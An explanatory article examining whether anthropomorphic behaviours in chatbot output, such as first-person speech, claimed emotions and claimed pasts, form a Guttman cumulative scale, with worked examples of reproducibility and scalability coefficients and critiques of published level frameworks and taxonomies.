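# Do anthropomorphic behaviours in language models form a single cumulative scale?

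## Human-like behaviours and the idea of a cumulative scale

Anthropomorphic behaviours are features of a language model's output that present the model as human-like. They range from using "I" to claiming plans, feelings, a body or a childhood. Some researchers arrange these behaviours in levels, each of which presupposes the one below. Others sort them into separate dimensions, so that a model can be high on one and low on another. If the levels view is right, the behaviours should form a *cumulative scale*, in which output with a rare behaviour, such as a claimed childhood, also contains all the more common ones. Social scientists have known how to test for such a scale since the 1940s.

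### What the behaviours look like

Two research groups have catalogued human-like behaviours from real output. DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, collected 395 exchanges from 50 public sources, most of them from 2022 to 2024, in which somebody had described a system as human-like or harmful. They sorted the wording into 19 types. Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, identified 17 behaviours in 2,000 ChatGPT replies from a public archive of user chats and in the answers to 100 prompts they had designed to draw out human-like talk. Both collections come from old systems, so the replies illustrate the behaviours but are weak evidence of how often current models produce them.

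The simplest case is first-person speech, such as "I apologize for the confusion", from a ChatGPT reply quoted by Karami and colleagues. The remaining examples come from the collection by DeVrio and colleagues. Claims of intention add an aim or a plan, as in "I try to be respectful and polite", from Microsoft's Bing Chat. The same chatbot also produced a claim to emotion, "I can feel happy, sad, angry, surprised, curious, and many other things." Claims to a body or a past are stranger. Google's LaMDA, an early conversational model, produced "I sit quietly for a while every day", and Meta's assistant produced a claim to have a child in a New York City school programme.

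Whether a statement counts as a human-like behaviour depends partly on the definition. DeVrio and colleagues note that an apology expresses remorse only if the reader takes it as sincere. Denials are harder to classify. When Karami and colleagues asked models directly about their inner states, they often got disclaimers such as "I don't have feelings or relationships the way humans do". DeVrio and colleagues argue that even a denial can come across as human-like, because it suggests a capacity for self-assessment, and Karami and colleagues classify a remark about lacking a personal name as "awareness". Counting behaviours therefore requires a rule. AnthroBench, the benchmark that Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) present in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, counts a trait such as emotion only where the model claims to have it, so "I don't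 feel sad" counts only as first-person speech.

### Claims, attributions and minds

Writers use the word "anthropomorphism" both for human-like behaviour in a machine's output and for people's interpretation of that output. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, keep the word for the interpretation and call the deliberate design of human-like cues "anthropomimesis". A person's judgement that a machine has a human trait is an *attribution*. People can make attributions without any matching behaviour from the machine, as when they name robot vacuum cleaners that make no claim to be human. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) gives this example, and also proposes levels of claimed humanness, which it treats as cumulative. A machine's output can also claim a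 human trait that the user does not attribute to it. DeVrio and colleagues quote a user who did not believe a companion chatbot's claim to a body. When the chatbot suggested going out for brunch, the user replied, "How can we 'grab brunch'? You're an AI..."

Evidence about which human traits people attribute to machines is not automatically evidence about how the machines behave. People might attribute these traits in a strict order (thought before feeling, for example) even if the machines' output followed no order. The reverse could also hold.

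Freire and colleagues treat whether a model actually has feelings or intentions as a separate question for each capacity, which observable performance alone does not settle. A scaling test cannot settle it either, because the test uses only a grid of ones and zeros recording which behaviours are present in which replies, and a system with an inner life could produce the same grid as a system without one. In this field, "claim" describes the wording of an output, without assuming that the model believes or means it.

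### From social distance to chatbot replies

The standard example of a cumulative scale is the sociologist Emory Bogardus's social distance scale. In *Measuring Social Distance* (1925), he gave 110 business men and schoolteachers a list of national and racial groups and seven possible relationships with their members. The relationships ran from marriage into the family, through club friendship, living on the same street, working in the same occupation and citizenship, to "visitors only" and exclusion from the country. Participants marked every relationship to which they would willingly admit each group. Bogardus explained in *Social Distance in the City* (1926) that sixty judges had ranked the relationships by the fellow-feeling each involves.

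Bogardus printed one completed form. The respondent gave the English five crosses, from marriage to citizenship, and the Danes two, for employment and citizenship. The respondent did not accept any group into the family by marriage while rejecting it as neighbours on their street.

In the vocabulary of scaling, each relationship on this form is an *item*, which the researcher scores 1 if it has a cross and 0 if it does not. The *respondent* is whatever unit receives the scores. For Bogardus it is a person judging one group, while in research on chatbots it may be a person, a model, a conversation or a single reply. To explain why the items occur together, researchers assume a *latent variable*, which is a quantity they do not observe. Here it is something like readiness for close contact. An item's *difficulty* is its place on that variable. Marriage is a harder item than citizenship because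 only people far along the scale accept it. Similarly, *Development of an international scale of socio-economic position based on household assets* starts from the idea that a household with a rarer asset could also own all the more common ones, and the latent variable is the household's economic position.

Two of Bogardus's seven relationships do not accumulate with the others because of their wording. Someone who would accept Danes as citizens leaves both "visitors only" and "exclude" blank. In a modern version of the scale, Mather, Jones and Moats (2017, *Improving upon Bogardus*) reworded the exclusion item as *not* excluding the group, so that every answer would run in the same direction. A badly worded item can prevent a set of items from forming a cumulative scale even when the underlying attitudes would support one.

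Even when items are well worded, some people's answers don't follow the expected order. Bogardus wrote that the order only "seems to constitute" a gradation and called for further experiments. Mather and colleagues imagine a farmer who is glad to have Mexican co-workers and friends but does not want them to become citizens. They asked 279 students whether they would accept members of various groups as marriage partners, roommates, friends, professors and fellow students, and 9 per cent answered out of order. Some were open to marrying a member of a group but unsure about sharing a room with one.

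The same reasoning carries over to chatbots. The four replies below are invented, and they form a perfect cumulative scale.

| Reply | Uses "I" | Claims an intention | Claims an emotion | Claims a past | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can list three hotels near the station." | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "I'm going to find you a quiet room." | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| "I'm going to find you a quiet room, because I worry about the noise." | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
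| "I'm going to find you a quiet room, because I worry about the noise. I slept badly there last spring." | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

In a cumulative scale, the ones in the table form a staircase, so a respondent's total is enough to fill in the whole row. Trochim explains in *Guttman Scaling* that a respondent with a score of four should have agreed with the first four statements. Louis Guttman, who set out the formal theory in 1944, stated that this kind of pattern is "necessary and sufficient" for expressing yes-or-no items as simple functions of one quantitative variable. *Simple Pictures are Guttman's Ideal* (1998) reprints the passage.

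Real replies do not always fit the cumulative pattern. "Glad you enjoyed it!", which Karami and colleagues took from ChatGPT, expresses a feeling without the word "I". In the collection by DeVrio and colleagues, Google's Bard wrote, "once I started trying higher-quality incense, I realized how much better it is." That sentence uses "I" and claims a past, but it states no intention and names no emotion, so it scores 1, 0, 0, 1. Its total of two matches the second row of the table, although the two replies have only the pronoun in common. A *Guttman error* occurs when a reply contains a rarer item but lacks a more common one. If the order in the table is right, both quoted replies contain at least one such error.

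Two isolated sentences are not enough to refute a cumulative scale. If each whole conversation counts as one respondent, an emotion missing from one sentence may appear three turns later, which removes the error. Grammar can also make behaviours appear to form a scale. In English, most ways of claiming a feeling require the word "I", so finding first-person speech at the bottom of the scale would largely reflect that rule. The informative comparisons are between behaviours that could easily occur separately, such as claiming an emotion and claiming a past.

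### Three claims that are easily run together

Behaviours can differ in how often they occur without forming a cumulative scale, so a chart that ranks them by frequency is not enough to establish one. *Frequency order* means only that some behaviours are more common than others. *Unidimensionality* means that one latent variable explains why the behaviours occur together. *Cumulative order* means that the rarer behaviours occur only where the more common ones do.

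Suppose a researcher codes 100 conversations and finds that the model claims to have emotions in 40 of them and a personal past in 20. Claiming emotions is more common, so it comes first in the frequency order. Each row of the following table is consistent with these counts.

| How the two behaviours are related | Both | Emotion only | Past only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative order | 20 | 20 | 0 | 60 |
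| One latent variable, with exceptions | 16 | 24 | 4 | 56 |
| No relation | 8 | 32 | 12 | 48 |
| Mutual exclusion | 0 | 40 | 20 | 40 |

In the cumulative row, every conversation with a claimed past also has a claimed emotion. The ladder holds without exception.

The row with exceptions would arise if the model slipped into a human persona in 50 of 100 conversations and neither behaviour occurred without the persona. Suppose each persona conversation has an 80 per cent chance of a claimed emotion and, independently, a 40 per cent chance of a claimed past. On average, 16 of the 50 persona conversations will contain both behaviours (50 × 0.8 × 0.4) and 4 will contain a claimed past without a claimed emotion (50 × 0.2 × 0.4). A single latent variable, the persona, explains the entire association between the two behaviours, but the order still has exceptions because the persona makes each behaviour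 more likely without guaranteeing either.

Where the two behaviours are unrelated, a claimed past appears in 8 of the 40 conversations with a claimed emotion and in 12 of the 60 without one, which is 20 per cent of each group. In the last row, the two behaviours never occur together, as might happen if emotions came up only in companionship chats and invented pasts only in product advice. A single variable that raised the chance of both, with nothing else linking them, could not produce that pattern. The frequency order can therefore stay the same even when unidimensionality and cumulative order fail completely. Because the published percentages for each behaviour would be identical in all four cases, telling the cases apart requires counting which behaviours occur together.

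The reverse inference is more straightforward. A perfect cumulative order implies a frequency order, since an item that occurs only when another does cannot be more common than that other item. By Guttman's result, one variable can also represent all the items. That variable could be the model's general tendency towards human-like talk, or merely how personal the user's questions were.

Items can share one latent variable without forming a usable cumulative scale, because their order can change along it. For example, expressions of emotion might be more common than claims of a personal past in mildly human-like conversations, but rarer in extremely human-like ones. Items that keep the same order of frequency at every level have an *invariant item ordering*. *Measuring What Matters in Trial Operations*, a study of a questionnaire for clinical trial sites, lists this as a requirement in addition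 to unidimensionality. *Construction of a questionnaire based on the Health Action Process Approach* reports a Dutch survey of parents about brushing their children's teeth, in which 27 items fitted one latent variable well enough for the total score to rank the parents. However, the items had no order that held throughout the scale, so the researchers could not tell from a parent's total which items that parent had endorsed.

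This matters for chatbots too, because a total score has a clear meaning only if models with the same total show much the same behaviours. Otherwise, two models with equal totals may differ in the behaviour that a user or regulator cares about. For example, one may only be chatty in the first person, while the other makes up a story about its childhood.

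## Theoretical proposals: ordered levels or separate dimensions

In an April 2026 workshop paper, Babel and colleagues sort robots and chatbots into four levels by what the systems claim about themselves, and argue that the levels are cumulative, each presupposing the one below. Other researchers sort much the same behaviours into separate kinds without ranking them. Neither group counted which behaviours occur together, so both proposals rest mainly on argument and the researchers' reading of examples.

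### Four levels of claimed humanness

Babel and colleagues define the levels by three properties. *Humanlikeness* covers features that resemble a person closely enough to make people anthropomorphise the system, such as a face, a voice or ordinary conversation. *Agency* means acting independently towards a goal. *Selfhood* adds a lasting identity and deeper mental states, such as emotions. A system's level depends on which of these properties its appearance, behaviour or wording suggest it has, not on which it has or which its users attribute to it.

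| Level | What the system claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no deception | None of the three | A robot vacuum cleaner that does not speak |
| 1: transparent | Humanlikeness, with reminders that it is a machine | "I am just a robot" |
| 2: implicit | Humanlikeness and agency, without reminders | "I believe in you! Keep going!" from an exercise coach |
| 3: explicit | Humanlikeness, agency and selfhood | "I will miss you if you die", to someone at risk of suicide |

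The framework is meant to help designers decide how much pretence a product needs. Under it, Level 1 would be the standard for most applications, and Level 3 would be allowed only in rare cases, such as saving a life. For that purpose, a level can be an overall judgement about a design, but a cumulative scale requires separate items that a coder can score one at a time.

### Why each level might require the one before

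Babel and colleagues argue for the order from the top level down. They say a self that has feelings must also be an agent, because selfhood without agency "lacks the foundational 'I' that feels and persists over time". Agency in turn requires humanlikeness, because a machine that claims to have goals must communicate them in a way people understand.

Babel and colleagues see the second step as the one that needs defending, since machines that look nothing like people can still seem purposeful. The classic demonstration is an animation by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel. Freire and colleagues report that viewers saw pursuit, conflict, fear and escape in the movements of triangles and circles. Babel and colleagues reply that the viewers attribute agency to shapes that make no claim to it. The same applies to a vacuum cleaner crossing a room. They argue that if a silent robot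 did move in a way that communicated a goal or an emotion, it would already be communicating like a human and so claiming humanlikeness.

This answers the objection but makes the step impossible to refute. If every way of communicating a goal counts as human-like, nobody can observe claimed agency without claimed humanlikeness. The problem is worse for chatbots, because the framework treats any use of human language as human-like, so every text reply scores 1 on humanlikeness. An item that every respondent passes will fit at the bottom of any scale, so it provides no evidence that the scale exists.

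Babel and colleagues also consider a vacuum cleaner programmed to say "I love to vacuum!" They reason that the sentence would count as a claim to humanlikeness because it is speech, to agency because it uses "I", and to selfhood because it expresses love. The vacuum cleaner would therefore go from Level 0 to Level 3 with one sentence. This is compatible with a cumulative scale, which concerns the claims that occur together and does not require a system to move up one level at a time. But the two lower claims are present only because the coder infers them from how the highest one is expressed.

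In *Conditions of Personhood*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a similar ordering of six conditions for being a person. He argued that each depends on the ones before it, except that the first three depend on each other: being rational, being something to which others ascribe mental states, and being the object of a certain attitude. Together these three are necessary for reciprocity, the ability to take the same attitude towards others. Reciprocity is necessary for verbal communication, which is necessary for a special kind of consciousness, such as self-consciousness. Dennett was describing what a person has to *be*, but a chatbot can produce a sentence about its self-consciousness whether or not it meets any of the six conditions. Even if this ordering is correct, then, it would not show that chatbots' sentences about themselves follow the same order.

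### Dependent concepts and independent sentences

Even if one concept in the framework presupposes another, a chatbot reply that expresses the first need not express the second. For example, suppose that only an agent can be sad. The reply "That film made me sad" would still contain no plan, aim or decision.

In *What is psychologic?*, the psychologist Jan Smedslund (1990) distinguished between relationships that follow from the definitions of the terms and those that can be discovered only by observation. He called it "pseudo-empirical" to study the first kind as if it were the second. Geir Smedslund (2008), in *All Bachelors are Unmarried Men (p < 0.05)*, warned that researchers who do not analyse how their concepts are related may mistake a logical implication for an empirical finding. In the title's example, a survey would find no married bachelors, but only because "bachelor" means an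 unmarried man.

Someone coding chatbot replies therefore has to choose between two rules. The first rule counts implied claims, so every claimed emotion also scores 1 for agency. The scores will then fit a cumulative scale perfectly at that step, whatever the model produces. The second counts only what the wording expresses. The scores can then fail to fit the scale, so a fit would be informative.

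Babel and colleagues lean towards the first rule. They write that a system claiming selfhood must also claim agency "through acknowledging an 'I' or intentions". If the pronoun is enough, this step of the framework largely reduces to the fact that English speakers usually need "I" to describe their feelings. If intentions are necessary, the framework makes the substantial prediction that output that claims feelings will also claim aims. They present no data on that prediction and call for empirical work only on social norms about acceptable use.

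The conceptual step is also open to dispute. Freire and colleagues point out that researchers who study how people perceive minds often separate agency (such as planning and self-control) from experience (such as pain, hunger and other feelings). A newborn baby feels hunger but does not make plans. If people can feel without agency, there is little reason to expect a model's claims of feeling to depend on its claims of agency.

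Intentions are also difficult to code because they appear in both Level 2 and Level 3. A Level 2 system may "allude to self-directed intentions", whereas a Level 3 system claims intentions explicitly. Splitting the behaviour into two items, hinting and claiming, would separate the levels by definition, but the framework has no rule for deciding which item fits "I'm going to find you a quiet room".

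Level 3 also lists intentions, beliefs, desires, emotions and a lasting self together, joined by "and/or". Any one of them is enough for Level 3, and none has to come before another. The framework therefore gives no basis for predicting whether claimed emotions should be more common than a claimed past, which is one of the more informative comparisons.

### Order produced by grammar

English grammar makes first-person speech almost certain to be an easier item than claimed emotion, because sentences such as "I feel sad" contain both. The exceptions come from casual speech, where people often drop the pronoun, as in "So sorry to hear that". DeVrio and colleagues collected "Love that show!" and "Feeling bored" from real chatbots. If such phrases are more common in companion apps than in office assistants, how strong the scale appears will depend on which products a researcher samples.

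A keyword search can miss even these exceptions. The classification scheme in *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) sorts answers to prompts such as "Are you conscious?" by matching them against lists of phrases. Eight of the ten patterns that identify an assertion contain "I", including "I feel" and "I experience", and the other two are "yes" and "certainly". "Love that show!" matches none of them. The scheme makes sense for short answers to direct questions, but a scaling study that used it would almost never count a claimed emotion without first-person speech.

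In Spanish, "Estoy triste" ("I am sad") marks the first person in the verb ending, without a separate pronoun. A coder who counts only pronouns will therefore record an emotion without first-person speech, which is a Guttman error if first-person speech is the easier item. The error disappears if the coder also counts verb endings. DeVrio and colleagues studied only English output and expect anthropomorphism to differ between languages.

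A researcher can avoid much of this problem by leaving the first-person pronoun out of the scale, or by comparing only behaviours that share the same grammar. "I was sad" and "I was born in Leeds" both need a first-person subject, so if one claim regularly occurs only alongside the other, grammar does not explain the pattern.

Training can also produce an order. Ishikawa and Ikeda (2026), in *When AI Says It Feels*, note that developers generally train language models not to express feelings when adapting them to human preferences. They then used reinforcement learning to encourage expressions of feelings, intentions and self-awareness, with the model scoring its own output against a rubric, and all three increased. Claimed emotions may therefore be rare because of a company's policy rather than because they depend on other behaviours, and their difficulty could change with the next release.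 An order that held across models trained under different policies would be much better evidence for a scale.

### Why disclaimers do not accumulate

Disclaimers are outputs that deny or limit a human trait, such as "I am just a robot". They fit awkwardly into Babel and colleagues' framework because they belong to Level 1 and disappear above it. The table below presents the four levels as items.

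| Level | Human-like communication | Disclaimer | Agency without correction | Selfhood without correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The disclaimer column runs 0, 1, 0, 0, which does not fit a cumulative scale, where a behaviour present at one level must also be present at every higher level. Some item response models do allow the probability of an item to rise and then fall.

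An obvious repair is to reverse the item, as Mather and colleagues did with Bogardus's "exclude". "Contains no disclaimer" would run 1, 0, 1, 1 across the levels, which still fails because the vacuum cleaner at Level 0 is silent and so scores 1. But chatbots are never at Level 0, because they communicate in human language. For chatbots alone, the reversed item runs 0, 1, 1 and fits the scale. The repair would work if replies with disclaimers actually lacked the claims that belong to the higher levels.

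Statements at Level 1 often contain signs of Level 2. "I am just a robot" contains the pronoun "I", which Babel and colleagues list as a sign of Level 2. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes the same combination in most current models, which use "I" as a conscious person would while flatly denying that they are conscious. In one of the studies that Babel and colleagues re-examine, a humanoid robot told people that "my computer vision system" had counted the jelly beans in a jar. Babel and colleagues acknowledge that "my" could count as a claim of agency, but they lean towards Level 1 because the sentence seems intended to remind people that the robot is a machine.

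A defender of the framework could answer that "I" indicates Level 2 only when nothing corrects it. That makes the levels consistent, but they then describe the system's self-presentation as a whole and no longer correspond to a count of behaviours. Babel and colleagues apply the levels this way to a talking vacuum cleaner, which drops from Level 3 to Level 1 if it follows "I love to vacuum!" with "I'm just kidding" and a reminder that robots cannot love. A coder counting behaviours would still record the claim of love.

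Disclaimers also occur alongside stronger claims that are never retracted. DeVrio and colleagues quote the companion chatbot Replika describing a persistent feeling that "I'll always be just a robot toy", which claims an emotion and admits to being a machine in the same sentence. Microsoft's Bing Chat claimed "a right to some privacy and autonomy, even as a chat service". Karami and colleagues found that disclaimers coexisted with human-like expressions throughout the same interactions. These examples cannot show how common the combination is in current models, but they show that a disclaimer does not reliably indicate a low level of anthropomorphic behaviour.

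Researchers can disagree about whether a disclaimer makes a model seem more or less humanlike. Karami and colleagues give "As an AI language model, I cannot promote or indulge" as an example of a claim to rights and autonomy. Under the framework of Babel and colleagues, the opening words would count as transparency about being a machine. Users also interpret disclaimers differently. In the survey reported in *The Transparency Trap* (2026), some participants took disclaimers on AI-generated content as signs of honesty or self-awareness, and one said that this increased their confidence in the information. Those disclaimers concerned accuracy, so they are only loosely comparable to denials of feeling.

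The best measurements come from *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026), which studied eight open chat models with up to 9 billion parameters. Maczan used prompts that invited the models to describe themselves, with and without the chat template, the formatting that separates the user's turns from the model's. A judge model labelled each reply for disclaimers and for an "experiential voice", meaning wording such as "I feel" or "I wonder". It also rated, from 0 to 2, how strongly each reply referred to the model that wrote it.

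| Average over eight models | Without chat template | With chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimers | 36% | 53% |
| Experiential voice | 15% | 1% |
| Self-reference (0 to 2) | 1.27 | 1.90 |

Maczan concludes that disclaimers and claimed feelings are more like separate "buttons" than opposite ends of one slider. Maczan examined the internal activations of three of the models and computed one direction for the disclaiming voice and another for the experiential voice, which claims feelings. If the two voices were opposites, the directions would have a cosine similarity near −1. The actual values were between 0.17 and 0.44, so the directions were weakly aligned. Steering a model away from disclaimers reduced them but left the experiential voice mostly unchanged.

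The last row of the table is also a problem for a single scale. If one latent variable made both self-reference and claimed feelings more likely, the two should rise or fall together when it changes. The template increased self-reference but nearly eliminated claimed feelings. Part of the increase presumably comes from the disclaimers, which are themselves self-reference. The models are small by current standards, and average rates do not show which behaviours occur in the same reply. Even so, a researcher who scored disclaimers as "low anthropomorphism" would be assuming something that these results contradict.

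The coding scheme can hide the overlap between denials and assertions. *Who Put the I in AI?* gives each answer only one label and checks for denials before assertions. An answer such as "I don't have a body, but I feel curious" would therefore count only as a denial. In a dataset coded this way, denials and assertions would never appear together, even if every answer contained both. A study testing for a cumulative scale needs a separate yes-or-no score for each behaviour.

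### Taxonomies with separate kinds

DeVrio and colleagues do not rank their 19 types of expression. They offer five "lenses" for finding them: internal states, social positioning, materiality (having a body or physical experiences), autonomy and communication skills. One type can fall under several lenses, and they disclaim any hard boundaries between the categories. Karami and colleagues sort their 17 behaviours into five categories, which they call "distinct but interconnected dimensions":

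- simulating inner experience, such as reasoning or having a body
- social framing, such as building rapport or apologising
- autonomy and agency, such as making decisions
- identity, such as a personal style or talk about the model's own limits
- emotion, such as enthusiasm or empathy

Both teams developed these categories through reading and discussion. At least two researchers annotated each output that DeVrio and colleagues collected, and the whole team then grouped the annotations by theme. Two coders did most of the annotation for Karami and colleagues, who resolved disagreements by consensus and describe their classification as "inherently interpretive". This is a reasonable way to find out what kinds of behaviour exist, but it groups behaviours by similarity of meaning, and behaviours with similar meanings need not occur in the same replies.

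The two taxonomies also divide the behaviours differently. One places references to a body under materiality, while the other groups them with logical and moral reasoning. Karami and colleagues place empathy with emotion, but *Humanizing Machines* (Xiao, Ng and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a sign of advanced cognition. AnthroBench has four categories, which differ from those in both taxonomies. Each arrangement can be useful for its own purpose, but if chatbot output has statistical dimensions, the arrangements cannot all match them.

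Xiao and colleagues combine separate dimensions with ordered levels by grading perceptual, linguistic, behavioural and cognitive cues each from low to high. The words "I", "maybe" and "please" are low-level linguistic cues, while justifying actions and managing a conversation are high-level ones. They then merge the intensity of all four types into one setting that designers can turn up or down. But grades need not be cumulative. On the perceptual dimension, two dots for eyes are a low-level cue and realistic facial muscles are a high-level one, but a robot with a realistic face does not also have the dots. The combined setting is also limited because very different mixtures of cues can produce the same value.

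Behaviours of different kinds could still form a single scale. Addition, fractions and algebra are different kinds of mathematics, yet most pupils who can do algebra can also add. Emotion, embodiment and autonomy might be related in the same way. Karami and colleagues write that phrases expressing thought, apology and empathy in one reply create a "cumulative impression" of a human-like entity, meaning that their effects on the reader add up. This could happen whatever order the behaviours follow.

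The disagreement is therefore partly about terminology, and data on which behaviours occur together could settle the rest. DeVrio and colleagues made 3,954 annotations, about ten for each output, so such data are not hard to produce. Their collection of human-like or harmful outputs would be a poor sample, however, because it largely lacks the plain replies needed for the bottom of a scale. With a sample of ordinary conversations, researchers could test for a cumulative scale by counting how often a model claims a body without claiming an emotion. This should almost never happen if embodiment is the harder item on such a scale, and should happen as often as chance predicts if the two claims are unrelated.

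## Guttman's test: counting departures from a perfect order

Counting how often a model claims a body without claiming an emotion tests only one pair of behaviours. Louis Guttman devised a test for a whole set of items during the Second World War, while consulting for the United States Army, whose researchers were studying soldiers' morale. He wrote in 1944 that the routines "require no knowledge of statistics", and the test needs little more than sorting, counting and division. Researchers still use it, although it has a flaw that matters for chatbot data.

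### From a table of replies to a coefficient

In this invented example, a researcher has scored 100 chatbot replies on four behaviours: first-person speech, claimed intention, claimed emotion and claimed body. Each pattern gives the scores in that order, so 1100 means a reply that uses "I" and claims an intention but no emotion or body.

| Actual pattern | Replies | Pattern predicted from the total | Errors per reply | Errors in all |
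|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 10 | 0000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1000 | 40 | 1000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1100 | 20 | 1100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1110 | 12 | 1110 | 0 | 0 |
| 1111 | 4 | 1111 | 0 | 0 |
| 1010 | 10 | 1100 | 2 | 20 |
| 1001 | 2 | 1100 | 2 | 4 |
| 0010 | 2 | 1000 | 2 | 4 |
| All | 100 | | | 28 |

The test has four steps:

1. Order the items by frequency. First-person speech occurs in 88 replies, a claimed intention in 36, a claimed emotion in 28 and a claimed body in 6, so the patterns already run from the most common item to the rarest.
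2. Predict each pattern from its total, as if the scale were perfect. Every reply with a total of two, for example, gets the prediction 1100.
3. Count the errors, meaning the cells where the actual score differs from the prediction. A reply with the pattern 1010 has two errors, because it lacks the predicted intention and contains an emotion that the prediction leaves out.
4. Divide the errors by the number of cells and subtract the result from one. This gives the *coefficient of reproducibility*.

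The table has 400 cells (100 replies by four items) and 28 errors, so the coefficient is 1 − 28/400 = 0.93. Someone who knew only the order of the items and each reply's total could fill in 93 per cent of the cells correctly. Each of the 28 errors is a single cell, whereas a Guttman error involves a pair of items. The pattern 1010 has two wrong cells but only one Guttman error, an emotion without an intention.

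By convention, a set of items needs a coefficient of at least 0.90 to count as a scale, a threshold Guttman proposed. *Assessing early childhood developmental functioning in the parental screening tool* (2025) applies it to a screening questionnaire that covers 20 developmental milestones in 1,336 young children. The coefficient was exactly 0.90, which the study treats as meeting the criterion.

The invented replies pass Guttman's test comfortably, but one step of their supposed order is weak, because 12 of the 28 replies that claim an emotion do not claim an intention. The coefficient does not show this weakness because it averages over all 400 cells, most of which are easy to predict.

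### Two ways of counting errors

Guttman himself counted errors differently. For each respondent, he divided the ordered items into expected ones and expected zeros at the point that left the fewest scores out of place. The pattern 1010 then has only one error, since changing a single score turns it into 1000 or 1110. By this count, each of the 14 misfitting replies in the invented data has one error, and reproducibility rises to 1 − 14/400 = 0.965.

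This method does not always give a respondent a definite place on the scale. Linacre (1992), in *Stochastic Guttman Order*, uses the same pattern, 1010, to show this. Both 1000 and 1110 are one change away, so the reply could belong at level one or level three, although its total is two. Kenny and Rubin (1977), in *Estimating chance reproducibility in Guttman Scaling*, avoid the ambiguity by defining reproducibility so that everyone with the same total has the same predicted pattern. The table above uses this method.

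Counting from the totals is also stricter. Wilkins (1962), in *Factor Analysis and Multiple Scalogram Analysis*, attributes a more conservative count to Goodenough and notes that it tends to lower the coefficient. The choice of method can decide whether a scale passes. If 30 of 100 replies had the pattern 1010 and the rest fitted perfectly, reproducibility would be 0.85 counting from the totals and 0.925 by the other method. A published coefficient is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers say how they counted.

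### Allowing for very common and very rare items

A claimed body is absent from 94 of the 100 invented replies. Anyone who guessed "no body" every time would be right 94 times without knowing the totals or the order. Doing the same for every item, by always guessing its more common score, gives the *minimum marginal reproducibility*:

(0.88 + 0.64 + 0.72 + 0.94) / 4 = 0.795

Reproducibility cannot fall far when the items are this easy to guess. The *coefficient of scalability* therefore measures how much the totals improve on guessing, as a share of the improvement that was possible:

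(0.93 − 0.795) / (1 − 0.795) = 0.66

Guessing the more common score gets 82 cells wrong, and predicting from the totals gets 28 wrong. 1 − 28/82 is again 0.66. The usual minimum is 0.60, so the invented replies pass this test too.

The two coefficients can rank data sets differently. *Example of a Guttman Scale Analysis*, a teaching handout from California State University, Northridge, analyses ten respondents' answers to five questions. Reproducibility is 0.90, lower than for the invented replies, but scalability is higher, at 0.75. The handout's questions divide respondents more evenly, so guessing the more common answer to each would be right only 60 per cent of the time, and using respondents' totals improves more on those guesses.

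The sociologist Herbert Menzel introduced a coefficient of scalability in 1953 because reproducibility varies with how common the items are and with the respondents' scores. His formula also considers guessing by respondent, filling each row with its more common score, and uses whichever method of guessing makes fewer errors. In the invented data, guessing by respondent would produce 118 errors, so the formula uses the figure of 82. According to *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data* (Linacre, 2000), Menzel suggested a minimum "somewhere between .60 and .65", so 0.60 is the lenient end of a tentative range.

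Researchers often report both reproducibility and scalability. In *The Use of Electronic Data Capture Tools in Clinical Trials*, El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2009) built a six-level scale of how sophisticated a trial's data software is, with a reproducibility of 0.901 and a scalability of 0.79. They expected software with advanced features to have the basic ones too "by definition", so part of the order may come from the meaning of the words. The same can happen when a coder infers agency every time a language model claims an emotion.

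### A high coefficient without a scale

Suppose four unrelated behaviours occur in 95, 10, 5 and 2 per cent of replies. They do not form a scale, but their expected reproducibility is about 0.97.

Multiplying the rates shows why. The chance that a reply has only the first behaviour is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 80 per cent. Another 9 per cent of replies have only the first two behaviours, and 4 per cent have none. These three patterns fit a cumulative scale, as do the rarer 1110 and 1111, so about 93 replies in 100 fit by chance. The other seven have two errors each, apart from a tiny fraction with four, which makes about 14 errors in 400 cells.

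The rare behaviours cause few errors because they seldom occur, but when they do, they nearly always break the order. Five replies in 100 contain the third behaviour, and on average 4.5 of those lack the second. Assuming that a reply with the third behaviour also has the second would therefore be wrong nine times out of ten, even though the coefficient is well above 0.90.

Wilkins warned in 1962 that items almost everyone passes or fails will form a scale with nearly any other item. Chatbot data are prone to this problem because first-person speech is common and many of the more striking claims are rare. For example, claimed feelings were rare in Maczan's tests with the chat template.

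The next table compares the invented replies with what chance would produce. The middle column keeps the rates of the invented data (88, 36, 28 and 6 per cent) but assumes the behaviours are independent. The last column also assumes independence but uses the more extreme rates. Both columns give expected values for 100 replies.

| | Invented replies | Independent, same rates | Independent, extreme rates |
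|---|---|---|---|
| **Predicting from totals** | | | |
| Errors | 28 | 53 | 14 |
| Reproducibility | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Scalability | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| **Counting the fewest changes** | | | |
| Errors | 14 | 27 | 7 |
| Reproducibility | 0.965 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Scalability | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

The invented replies contain about half as many errors as chance would produce at the same rates, so their behaviours are related. Yet the unrelated behaviours in the last column have higher reproducibility, so ranking the data sets by this coefficient would put the one with no structure first.

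Scalability is a better guide, but only when the researcher counts errors from the totals, which is the stricter method. Both sets of independent behaviours then fall well short of 0.60. If the researcher instead counts the fewest changes needed to reach a perfect order, both sets pass that threshold and the 0.90 threshold for reproducibility, so four unrelated behaviours can meet both conventions.

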